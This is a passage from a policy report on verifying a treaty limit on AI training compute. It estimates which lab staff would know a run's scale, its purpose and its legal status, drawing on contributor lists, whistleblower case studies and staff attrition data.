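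The engineers who divide a model across chips also need to know its dimensions. Meta's engineers gave the first and last groups of chips one layer fewer each because those groups had extra work to do. In Microsoft AI's ladder, the number of layers fixes nearly all the other dimensions, so an engineer who knew the ladder and was dividing up 78 layers could look up the parameters.

The training schedule shows roughly how many tokens the run will use. Meta planned 1.2 million steps, with about 8 million tokens per step for the first 2.87 trillion tokens and 16 million per step after that. This comes to 16.3 trillion tokens, 5% more than the run actually used. An engineer with access to the settings could estimate the scale before the run began.

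Some specialists could work with less information. Someone who writes the code for one mathematical operation on one chip needs to know the size of the calculation but not the number of chips. However, GPT-4's list shows that people rarely stay in such a narrow role. The lead for Triton, the software OpenAI used to write this kind of code, also helped watch the run.

*Gemini* (2023) explains that Google used a single program to direct all the training, which greatly simplified the engineers' work. Anyone who could read that program while it ran could presumably have seen how many chips it controlled.

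### Why engineers need to see the whole cluster

Llama's chips worked in step, so one failure could stop all 16,384 of them. During the 54 days covered by its failure log, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for example to update software or change the data. The other 419 were unexpected and came about every three hours on average:

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
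| Chips and their memory | 268 |
| Software | 56 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of servers | 32 |
| Other server parts | 21 |
| Unknown | 7 |

The symptoms of a fault often appear far from its source. When a chip or link fails, another chip may stop while it waits for data, without a clear error message. A chip that is slow but still working can delay thousands of others, which looks like slow communication. To find the cause, Meta's engineers recorded messages throughout the cluster and looked for the groups of chips where delays began. An engineer who could see only one rack of servers would often see only the effects of a fault somewhere else.

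Some faults don't stop the run. While training Gemini's largest model, Google expected hardware to silently corrupt a calculation every week or two, so its engineers repeated calculations exactly to find the faulty machine. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from an OpenAI discussion, describes a similar problem with GPT-4.5, a crash that occurred once every hundred or thousand steps. The team could easily have ignored it but kept looking for the cause. OpenAI also built tools to tell hardware faults from mistakes in the code, which required knowledge of both.

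A cluster also doesn't need many people on duty. Only three of the 466 interruptions in the log required significant manual work, because software handled the rest. So the number of engineers who need to see the whole cluster depends more on how many people build and improve that software than on how often chips fail. A developer with less reliable software would need more people to step in. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the GPT-4.5 run was at the edge of what his team could keep up with.

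People on duty can learn a run's scale even without detailed access. OpenAI's team had a status tracker with an expected finish date, which moved from about two years away to a more realistic date as engineers fixed problems. Anyone who could see that date and knew the number of chips had most of the inputs to the hardware formula. A developer could show junior staff only the model's prediction error and a list of faults, but someone would have to take over when the cause of a fault was unclear. One speaker said about half of the worrying signs turned out to be harmless, so whoever took over would need enough information to judge when to stop the run.

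Network engineers could more easily work without knowing how many parameters or training tokens a run has, but they can see how many chips are exchanging data. Meta's cluster had eight groups of 3,072 chips, with slower connections between the groups, so its engineers had to plan where to place the job and would have known that it filled more than five groups.

Splitting a run across several sites limits what staff at each site can see. Gemini's largest model used chips in multiple data centres, and GPT-4.5 used multiple clusters because no single one had enough computing power. A technician who replaces broken chips at one site might know only that site's share, but the engineers who connect the sites see the total. The people who build data centres and keep them running are a separate group, and some of them would notice how much electricity a run uses. Meta's chips alone could draw about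 11 megawatts, and the load on the grid changed by tens of megawatts when they started or stopped together.

### Storage and data

File sizes can reveal both terms of the token formula. Llama's text averaged 3.94 characters per token in English, so 15.6 trillion tokens would fill about 60 terabytes. The size of a saved copy of the model depends on the number of parameters. But that copy includes inactive parameters, so storage engineers could easily overestimate the compute. For DeepSeek-V3, using all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

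Storage engineers mainly need to know how much data arrives and how fast, so a developer could limit what else they see without stopping the work. They would still see signs of a large run. Meta's chips saved copies of the model in short bursts that overloaded the storage network, and the size of those bursts would suggest how many machines were taking part.

Data staff usually know the number of tokens but not the size of the model, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about the run's compute. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 used almost the same number of tokens, yet Llama took nearly 12 times as many FLOP. But the token count alone can rule out a small run. Training any model with more than about 11 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens would exceed the treaty's limit.

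Most people who prepare data work on only part of it. Multilingual text made up 8% of Llama's training data and computer code 17%, so someone who cleaned web pages in one language would have little idea of the total. The people who decide the mixture see much more, because they compare mixtures in scaling trials. At Meta, they also changed the mixture during the run. Ten of GPT-4's 36 data contributors are also listed under other pretraining headings, so they saw much more of the run than its data.

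### Evaluation, allocation and finance

Evaluation staff could estimate a run's scale from how well the model predicts text, if they had the lab's scaling law. Microsoft AI fits the formula L = A × C^(−α) + E, where L is the prediction error, C is the training compute, and the other letters are constants measured from smaller models. Rearranging it gives C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α). This estimate is imprecise because α is usually small. If α were 0.1, a 5% error in L − E would change the estimate of C by about 60%.

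Few evaluators need both pieces of information. OpenAI's more than 50 outside experts could test GPT-4 in areas such as biology and cybersecurity without knowing its prediction error. At OpenAI, six of the 21 people credited with testing GPT-4's general abilities were also among the 42 who worked on pretraining. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's best test of progress was the model's prediction error on the company's private code. Staff joked that this number was the model, which suggests many employees had seen it, though few would have tried to convert it to FLOP.

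People who allocate computing power have a much clearer view. They know how many chips each project gets and for how long, so they can estimate a run's scale using the hardware formula and a guess at utilisation. GPT-4's list credits only two people with this work, but it leaves out Microsoft's infrastructure staff, some of whom must have known as much.

Finance staff could work out the scale of a run by dividing its cost by the hourly price of a chip, which gives the chip-hours. DeepSeek assumes $2 per chip-hour, which puts V3's pretraining at $5.3 million. At the same price and speed, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.6 million. MiniMax spent $253 million on research and development in 2025, so an accountant there might not notice a bill that size. A company also uses the same chips for experiments and customers, and an accountant doesn't need to know how much of the bill belongs to one run.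 Similarly, procurement staff know how many chips the company bought but not necessarily what each one is used for.

### Newer and less detailed lists

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credits many more people with training than the GPT-4 report did:

| Group for GPT-4.5 | Core | Other contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 22 | – |
| Research | 31 | 45 |
| Scaling | 32 | 55 |

These 185 people are nearly three times as many as the 68 in GPT-4's pretraining groups, but the headings aren't equivalent. At least six people listed under scaling had worked on GPT-4's deployment, so "scaling" may include engineers who serve the model to customers. The research group may also include data and post-training staff. Nearly all of the 22 foundational contributors and 32 core members of the scaling group probably knew how large the run was. Those two groups total 54 people, but the number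 who knew could be much higher.

OpenAI's list for o1 doesn't show who held these roles. It sorts 168 entries for reasoning research by seniority and divides only the safety work by function. For example, it names 17 people under safety infrastructure but has no heading for the cluster. Still, 16 of the 42 people from GPT-4's pretraining groups appear on the o1 list, so a list that omits pretraining can still include people who are likely to know about it.

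Of the 34 leads for Google's Gemini 1.0 model, four led infrastructure, four led the codebase and the division of work across chips, and two led text. These ten almost certainly knew the full scale of the run. The three data leads, four vision and audio leads, and five operations leads may have known it too, since Google trained the model on text, images, audio and video together. The list of leads doesn't show how many people worked under each one.

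A smaller run may need fewer people in these roles. The K2-Horizon team in Abu Dhabi had 18 people in pretraining methods and infrastructure, compared with 42 for GPT-4, but it copied much of its design from published models.

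## Judging who must also know the purpose

An engineer who works out that a run has passed 10²⁴ FLOP still needs to know what the model is for and whether the treaty's technical body has authorised the run before they can report a violation. A developer needs many of its staff to understand the model, but very few to understand its legal position. Inspectors therefore can't assume that everyone who knows the scale of a forbidden run also knows that it is forbidden, though they can do a lot to help those people find out.

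### Scale, function and permission

Suppose a network engineer notices that one job has filled a cluster of 2,048 chips for three weeks. At DeepSeek's speed, that is long enough to pass the treaty limit. A manager has said that the model will help design medicines and that the technical body approved it. Nothing in the engineer's work contradicts this, because the traffic between chips depends on the model's size and how the software divides it, and hardly at all on the subject of the training data.

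The person who chose the data for the same run would be much harder to mislead about what the model does, because a model for designing medicines has no obvious use for trillions of tokens of web text and computer code. But even that person might believe the technical body had made an exception for a general model, since they couldn't tell from the data whether it had.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the employees who would have information about each kind of violation. They include the officials who order or coordinate it and the engineers who defeat any monitoring of the chips, and both groups would have to know the purpose of the work to do their jobs. For a hidden data centre, the list also includes construction, maintenance and security staff, and the suppliers of chips and energy. These people may never learn what runs on the chips, but they could still report a site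 that the country had failed to declare.

The table gives a judgement for each role, based on what the work requires. Nobody seems to have tested such judgements by asking staff.

| Role | Knows what the model is for | Knows that the run is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who order the project | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who defeat monitoring or write false declarations | Probably | Yes |
| Pretraining leads | Yes | Probably |
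| People who choose the data mixture or the tests | Yes | Only if told or able to check |
| Distributed training engineers | Probably | Only if told or able to check |
| Network and storage engineers | Only if told | Only if told or able to check |
| Builders and suppliers | Seldom | Seldom, but may know of an undeclared site |

### Secrecy in a weapons programme and at AI labs

A state can employ many people without telling most of them what they are making. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Many workers at its uranium plants learned what they had been producing only after the bombing of Hiroshima. At Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, the authorities separated the working groups and let staff discuss their work only with their closest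 colleagues.

But the physicists at Los Alamos knew they were designing a bomb, and they resemble a modelling team more closely than the plant workers do. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design to the Soviet Union. The precedent suggests that a state can hide a project's purpose from its cluster technicians more easily than from its researchers.

AI companies already restrict access to unreleased work. The best-documented case is OpenAI's "information tenting", which the *Financial Times* described in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* relays the newspaper's report that employees may enter only projects for which they have specific clearance. While OpenAI was developing o1, code-named Strawberry, only cleared staff could discuss it in shared parts of the office, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. One person told the *Financial Times*, "You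 either had everything or nothing." OpenAI has since refined the system.

That complaint suggests that tenting separated o1 from the rest of the company but did much less to separate people within the project. OpenAI later credited about 235 people on o1. Some of them probably joined late or had only limited access, but if even half were inside the tent, more than a hundred people knew what the model was for. The policy was meant to stop rivals from copying OpenAI's work, so the company had no reason to hide the model's purpose from the project's own researchers.

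Many more people could know what a frontier model was for than could copy it. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work in the labs would not require direct access to the model's full parameters, so the strictest security rules would affect only small groups. Those groups are the people who could copy the model, so their size is not an estimate of how many could know its purpose.

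There seems to be no comparable public account of project clearances at Google DeepMind. Google credited over 3,000 people on Gemini 2.5, which suggests that knowledge of its main model is widespread, though the list doesn't show what any of them knew before release. In 2024, Liang described DeepSeek as a lab where researchers could use the cluster and join projects freely. The published evidence on how labs restrict knowledge internally therefore comes almost entirely from one newspaper report about one company.

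### Why modellers share information

In Interconnects, Lambert advises labs to avoid information silos between individuals and between teams. People need to build quickly on what has just worked for a colleague. Leaders also depend on information from the people who train the models, who are the first to learn what the models can do. Lambert would keep teams apart only where they don't have to design things together. In a footnote, he concedes that some silos are inevitable because the best employees hold so much of the know-how.

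Lambert also says training teams need "extreme isolation" from the company's other goals. This fits OpenAI's tenting, since a project can be closed to outsiders while its members talk freely. In both accounts, the people on the project would mostly know what they were building.

Staff can also infer a model's function from their work. Someone who builds practice environments for programming agents knows that the model is supposed to program. Someone who chooses between versions of a model by their scores must know which abilities count. A person who cleans web pages in one language would learn much less. No published experiment seems to have tried to measure how well staff can work out the rest from a partial view.

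All of this concerns what the model does. An architecture works equally well whether or not the run is authorised, so no technical decision depends on permission. Lambert's argument is therefore good evidence that modellers must know the model's function, but almost no evidence that they must know its legal status.

Staff might still notice from their surroundings that something was wrong. An authorised run above the limit would presumably come with inspectors, monitoring equipment and paperwork, and engineers who had worked on one would wonder why these were missing from the next run. Scher recommends teaching researchers at high-risk organisations the rules, the penalties and how to report a violation, which would make such signs easier to recognise.

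### What dividing the work costs

Tenting frustrated some teams at OpenAI and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. No one has reported other drawbacks or given a figure for the delay. OpenAI still finished o1, so clearances at that level didn't prevent a successful project.

Stricter division inside a project would probably do more harm. Engineers would find it harder to trace faults across the cluster, and researchers who couldn't see each other's results might repeat failed experiments or make changes that conflict. These problems are plausible, but nobody has measured how many errors stricter division causes. A government that only wanted to match an older model might accept delays that a company competing for customers would not.

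Secrecy also shrinks the pool of people a state can use. A standard American background check can take months or years. AI Frontiers notes that, by some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, so an American project might not be able to clear many of the people it wanted.

Clearance records would show how many people a lab admitted to a project and when, which the contributor list can't. Comparing the speed of projects before and after a lab introduced tenting would help less, because the models, tools and staff all changed at the same time.

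The most direct test would be a trial at a willing lab before any treaty exists. Researchers could ask a random sample of staff how large the current run is, what it is for and whether the company has declared it to anyone. They could then compare the answers with the facts. If most network engineers could answer the first question but few could answer the last, inspectors would know they had to supply the missing information themselves.

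### Interviews and signed statements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how they could do that. The developer would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit would not reveal who had talked. Each employee would read what the developer had declared about his or her own work. Representatives of both sides would supervise, but neither could see the screen. The employee could then tell the inspectors in confidence whether the declaration was true.

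This would help the network engineer in the earlier example a great deal. The engineer wouldn't need to know anything about the training data, only to check for a declared medical run that had used 2,048 chips for three weeks. If there was none, the manager had lied. People who know only a run's scale could then, in effect, tell that it is forbidden.

The two sides would agree on the permitted questions beforehand, and employees could tell the developer if inspectors pressed them for trade secrets. Scher instead suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview. That would protect the researcher from misconduct by inspectors, but also put an official of the suspected government in the room. An employee with something to report would be safer in a private interview.

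Even private interviews could fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that a developer might divide its work so well, and choose such loyal people, that all the accomplices would lie. A covert project would not send its staff to interviews, so inspectors would have to find them by other means. Polygraphs would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

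The case for relying on staff also starts by counting far more people than would need to know that a run was forbidden. The same report estimates that large-scale AI development involves "typically hundreds" of people, based on contributor lists that include those for GPT-4 (287 names) and Gemini (1,254).

Scher also proposes regular signed statements. Several independent employees of a high-risk organisation, for example five or more from different divisions, would attest that no restricted research was active or planned. The proposal is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher considers the idea cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

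Dividing the work makes these statements even weaker, because an employee who knows nothing can sign honestly. Having inspectors choose the signatories at random would help. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 technical staff know about a forbidden run. Five random signatories would include at least one of the 50 about 23% of the time, and 30 would include one 79% of the time. A signatory who knew might still lie, so the statement would mainly add a criminal penalty for lying. It would also give the other signatories a reason to ask questions before signing.

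### What known whistleblowers had in common

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on who reports wrongdoing. Beri and Baker randomly sampled 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Where a fact was unknown for some cases, they give a range instead of a single percentage.

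| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, among others | At least 87% |
| Made the first report within a year of discovery | At least 67% |
| Made the first report inside the organisation | 50% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
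| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |

The second row matters most. Nearly all of these people understood what was wrong, which suggests that someone who knows only that a run is large is unlikely to blow the whistle. But the sample exaggerates this, because it includes only reports that succeeded and became well known, and leaves out people who reported a vague suspicion and got nowhere.

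For the same reason, the study can't show how often people who know about wrongdoing report it. That would require counting the colleagues who knew and kept quiet. Beri and Baker looked for these colleagues but found too little information to publish. Figures like the 1% chance per person used earlier to illustrate secrecy are therefore still assumptions.

Two of the findings are discouraging for a treaty. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their organisation, though at least 83% eventually reported outside it. In a secret state project, an internal complaint would warn the people running it before inspectors heard anything. Many witnesses acted within a year, which is fast enough to stop a three-year fraud, but a training run can pass the limit in weeks and finish in months, so the model might already exist by the time someone reported it.

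Fear of retaliation also seems to discourage reports. It was a deterrent in at least 43% of the cases, even though everyone in the sample did report. The fear is probably stronger among people who stay silent, and a government can punish people more severely than an employer can.

Beri and Baker recommend legal protection, anonymous channels and financial rewards for whistleblowers. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. A treaty body might need another source of money for rewards, because a state that breaks the treaty may never pay a fine. The body would also need staff to sort the reports. The Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people.

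### Lab staff who have spoken out

AI employees have recently been willing to criticise their companies at some personal risk. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

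In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic and had worked on pretraining, so he probably knew the approximate scale of some runs. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports Coxon's complaint that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so staff can evidently voice some criticism without leaving.

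David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Someone in that job would know what a model could do and what it was for, but wouldn't necessarily know how much computing had gone into it. Robinson wrote in The Atlantic in October that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. He also called OpenAI's culture broken in an interview with Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

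Both men went public as they left, whereas at least 77% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported while still employed. Neither reported a breach of a secret agreement. Their cases show that people with relevant knowledge will accept some personal loss to warn the public, but not that they would disclose the details of a training run or contact a foreign inspector.

A case from the same autumn comes closer to that. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they broke its rules (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). These reports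 don't make clear what the researchers shared or why, so the case may not count as whistleblowing, but it would probably make colleagues more careful about contacting outsiders.

Anonymous contact with the press seems to be more common. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report in Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back.

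Information about unreleased models therefore leaves these companies, despite tenting at OpenAI. Even if all the sources were employees, two dozen people would be about 0.2% of the two companies' combined staff. That percentage can't be treated as a reporting rate, because nobody knows how many employees had the same information or how many of them a reporter approached. The sources also described how powerful the models were and how hard they were to control, which people can know without knowing the scale of a training run.

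These people were also free to resign, speak to reporters and find other work. A government running a secret project would choose staff it trusted and could threaten them with prison. But the conduct these critics objected to was mostly legal. Clear evidence of a broken treaty might persuade people to come forward who would not risk their careers over a disagreement about safety.

Whistleblowers still have only partial legal protection. American whistleblower laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and bills to protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger were still pending in August 2026. California's AI law has a much higher threshold, a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments also narrowed the group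 of employees it covers.

The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary laws didn't help them, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. A treaty written into national law would remove that obstacle for forbidden runs. Sayidali and colleagues favour protecting anyone who reasonably believes there is a danger, without requiring proof. A similar rule for treaty violations would protect the network engineer who finds no matching declaration, even if the run turns out to have permission.

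## Adding the people who have left

An engineer who resigns halfway through a training run still knows about it, and the replacement soon will too. The number of people who know about the run therefore grows even if the team stays the same size.

Suppose a team of *N* people loses a share *a* of its members each year and replaces them all. It then hires *aN* people a year, and after *t* years the number who have ever belonged to it is:

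*N* × (1 + *a* × *t*)

A team of 200 people with annual attrition of 10% loses 20 people each year. If it replaces them, it still has 200 members after three years, but 260 people have worked on it. For a growing team, the number of people who have left is roughly the annual attrition rate times the average team size times the number of years.

The formula assumes that nobody comes back and that each newcomer learns as much as the person they replaced. Counting people who left adds little for a short project. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 54 days, and a team of 150 with 10% annual attrition would lose about two people in that time. If the whole run takes a year, from data preparation to release, leavers add about 10% to the total. Departures after the run don't raise the total, because those people are already counted, but they put more of the people who know about the run outside the employer's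 control.

### Matching the DeepSeek names

DeepSeek's successive lists allow a direct estimate of attrition. The V3 list from December 2024 has 150 technical names, ten of them starred because those people had already left. DeepSeek published the V4 list 16 to 18 months later. By then, the other 140 people divided as follows:

| Status of the 140 people | Number |
|---|---|
| On the V4 list without a star | 125 |
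| On the V4 list with a star | 6 |
| Starred on the V3.2 list, missing from V4 | 3 |
| Moved to business and compliance by V3.2, missing from V4 | 2 |
| Missing from V4, never starred | 4 |

Fifteen people are either starred or missing, but only nine have certainly left. The other six may have moved to work that the V4 list doesn't cover, or DeepSeek may have stopped crediting them. The V3.2 list confirms three departures that would be unexplained absences if we compared only V3 with V4.

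Changed names add some uncertainty. Four of the 125 people appear on the V3 list only by initials and surname. If all four matches are wrong, the number starred or missing rises to 19. That number could also be too high, because a missing person might appear on the V4 list under a new name. One unusual surname appears with a Chinese first name on the V3.2 list and an English one on the V4 list, and probably belongs to the same person. But none of the initials on the V4 list fits any of the missing people.

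Among 140 people over that period, nine departures would be about 5% a year, 15 would be about 8%, and 19 would be about 10%. The three lists combined support the middle figure. They name about 290 different technical people, of whom 260 were still there when V4 came out. About 22 of the others left after V3, including seven who first appear on a later list. For a team averaging 200 people over 1.4 years, those 22 departures are also about 8% a year.

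The true rate may be slightly higher, because the lists omit anyone who joined and left without being credited. Some people also return. One of the ten starred names on the V3 list appears without a star on both later lists.

### Retention at Western labs

The most widely quoted figures for Western labs come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which compiles them from public LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The annual loss is one minus the square root of the two-year retention rate, or about 11% for Anthropic (1 − √0.80).

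These figures describe an early period. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, so a few dozen departures would have changed the result a lot. The data also cover all employees, including lawyers and salespeople, and the Meta figure covers the whole company. People may also be slow to update their LinkedIn profiles after they leave.

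SignalFire (2026) reports that about 9% of engineers at 12 large technology companies leave each year, compared with about 13% of sales and design staff. It gives no new retention figures for the AI labs, but if they follow the same pattern, the older figures probably overstate how fast their technical staff leave.

A newer dataset from the British company Zeki Data covers only technical staff. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, excluding managers and interns. Zeki publishes the number of arrivals for each departure, which in 2025 was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

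These ratios and the growth rate of the staff together give an estimate of attrition. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. At that rate, a staff of 100 would gain 97 people in a year. Each departure comes with 5.7 arrivals, a net gain of 4.7, so about 21 people would leave. The staff would average about 149 over the year, which makes attrition 14%. The same calculation for Anthropic, with growth of 152%, gives about 4%. Both results are rough because they combine a growth rate for several years with a ratio for one year.

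About 12 people joined DeepMind for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, compared with about two in the third quarter of 2026. If its technical staff were still growing at 27% a year, Zeki's figure for the whole period, nearly a quarter would be leaving each year. Growth has probably slowed, so the actual share leaving is likely to be lower.

Names can be matched for one DeepMind team in the same way as for DeepSeek's. The paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, listed 29 authors in 2021, and 13 of them have since left, or about 11% a year. DeepMind also moved most of the original authors to other work in the year to July 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report that Nolan cites. People who change projects inside a company keep what they know, just as leavers do, but retention figures don't count them as departures.

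| Organisation | Group | Basis | Leaving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Technical names, V3 list | Name match | 5–10% |
| Anthropic | All staff, early recruits | SignalFire | 11% |
| Anthropic | Researchers and engineers | Zeki | about 4% |
| Google DeepMind | All staff, early recruits | SignalFire | 12% |
| Google DeepMind | AlphaFold2 authors | Name match | 11% |
| OpenAI | All staff, early recruits | SignalFire | 18% |
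| OpenAI | Researchers and engineers | Zeki | about 14% |
| Meta | All staff, early recruits | SignalFire | 20% |
| 12 large technology companies | Engineers | SignalFire | 9% |

For a technical team at an AI lab, 10% a year is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of about 5% to 20%.

### Where people went in 2025 and 2026

Most of the well-known moves were between competitors. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. OODA Loop reports that Mark Zuckerberg often personally made the offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Meta hired all three people in OpenAI's Zurich office, according to Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026).

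In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gained the most from staff moving between labs. That June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, within a day of each other. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

About 60% of DeepMind's leavers joined one of three direct rivals, so some of them will know the scale of runs at two companies. Even a short stay can teach someone a lot. Jacob Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic when he resigned to warn the public, but *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) quotes him as being frightened of the models the company was about to train.

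OpenAI has lost people too. 凤凰网's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026) reports that a researcher who had worked on its GPT base models returned to China in November 2026. A theoretical physicist announced the same month that he was leaving, about five months after news of his hiring. A former employee in another country is harder for the old employer to sue and for its government to watch. The same would apply to someone who left a secret project and managed to go abroad.

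The evidence for xAI is weaker. The website TensorFeed states that none of xAI's 11 co-founders remained by April 2026, but doesn't show where they went. At Alibaba, the Qwen team's technical lead, Junyang Lin, stepped down in March 2026.

Others left to start companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. In August 2026, Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers left to start Discovery Loop. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that people who start companies often bring some friends. Former colleagues who work together could check each other's memories of a training run, which would make a report more credible than one person's account.

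### What companies accuse leavers of taking

Trade-secret cases show what employers fear losing when staff leave. In August 2025, xAI sued an engineer who had helped train its Grok models, alleging that he copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. The next month, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI staff had taken source code and that a senior finance executive had brought OpenAI knowledge of how xAI builds data centres so quickly. OpenAI rejected the accusations.

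In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI supercomputers, including the design of its chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together.

These cases mostly concern files because copying leaves traces that a company can show a court. They are a poor guide to what leavers know, since most take no files and have only what they remember. That may be enough to detect a treaty violation, because a few facts about the chips and the running time can point to one.

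### Non-compete terms and paid notice

Fortune (2025) lists "strict noncompetes" among the ways AI companies try to keep researchers. Whether these can be enforced depends on where a person works. California enforces almost none of them, so most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic can join a rival immediately. British courts may enforce reasonable ones. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had held some British staff to noncompetes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. Chinese law allows noncompetes of up to two years for senior and technical staff and others who handle secrets, if the employer pays compensation during that time.

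A year's wait could greatly reduce the commercial value of what someone knows. DeepSeek took less than a year and a half to get from V3 to V4, so a technique that was new when a researcher left might be ordinary by the time they could use it elsewhere. Where the terms are enforceable, they probably slow the spread of methods between labs.

A non-compete restricts where someone works, but it does much less to keep a run secret, because a former engineer doesn't need a job at a rival to talk to an inspector. The fact that a run took place also doesn't go out of date. Confidentiality clauses are the main obstacle, and the draft agreement would cancel them for people who report violations. Paid notice could still delay a report by months, because someone who depends on the money may wait until the payments end.

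Attempts to keep knowledge inside a company can also lead people to leave. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some of them. Zeki's researchers think this may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish. The only evidence is that the stricter rules and the departures came at about the same time, and higher pay elsewhere could explain many of the departures.

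### Turnover in a secret state project

A secret government project would probably lose fewer of its researchers than a company does. Rivals couldn't easily recruit people whose work they didn't know about. The state could also choose loyal staff and make it hard for them to resign or travel. The drawback for the project is that people who would otherwise have resigned would stay and keep learning about it.

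Turnover could be much higher among support staff. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project at some point, about four times its peak workforce. Many were construction and plant workers who stayed only briefly. A modern project would have similar turnover while contractors built its data centre. This would add many former workers who could report an undeclared site, but hardly any who know what runs on the chips.

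The exact attrition rate matters less for a short project than for a long one. Over one year, 20% attrition adds at most a fifth to the number of people who know. Over five years, it would double that number.

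## A worked estimate of how many people know

Attrition is only one of the things that decide how many people end up knowing about a run. One formula combines it with the others:

people who know = *s* × *T* × (1 + *a* × *t*) + *m* + *v*

Here *T* is the number of technical staff on the project, *s* is the share of them who know, *a* is the share who leave each year, and *t* is the length of the project in years. *m* is the number of managers and officials who know, and *v* is the number of outsiders who know, such as suppliers. Officials and suppliers change jobs too, but their numbers are so uncertain that correcting for this turnover would add little.

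### A lean team

DeepSeek's team for V4 is a good first case because most of what can be measured about a team has been measured there.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed | Section it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | 270 | Measured: technical names on the V4 list | Comparing the published lists |
| *a* | 0.1 | Estimated from matched names and career data | Adding the people who have left |
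| *t* | 1.5 | Assumed, close to the gap between V3 and V4 | Adding the people who have left |
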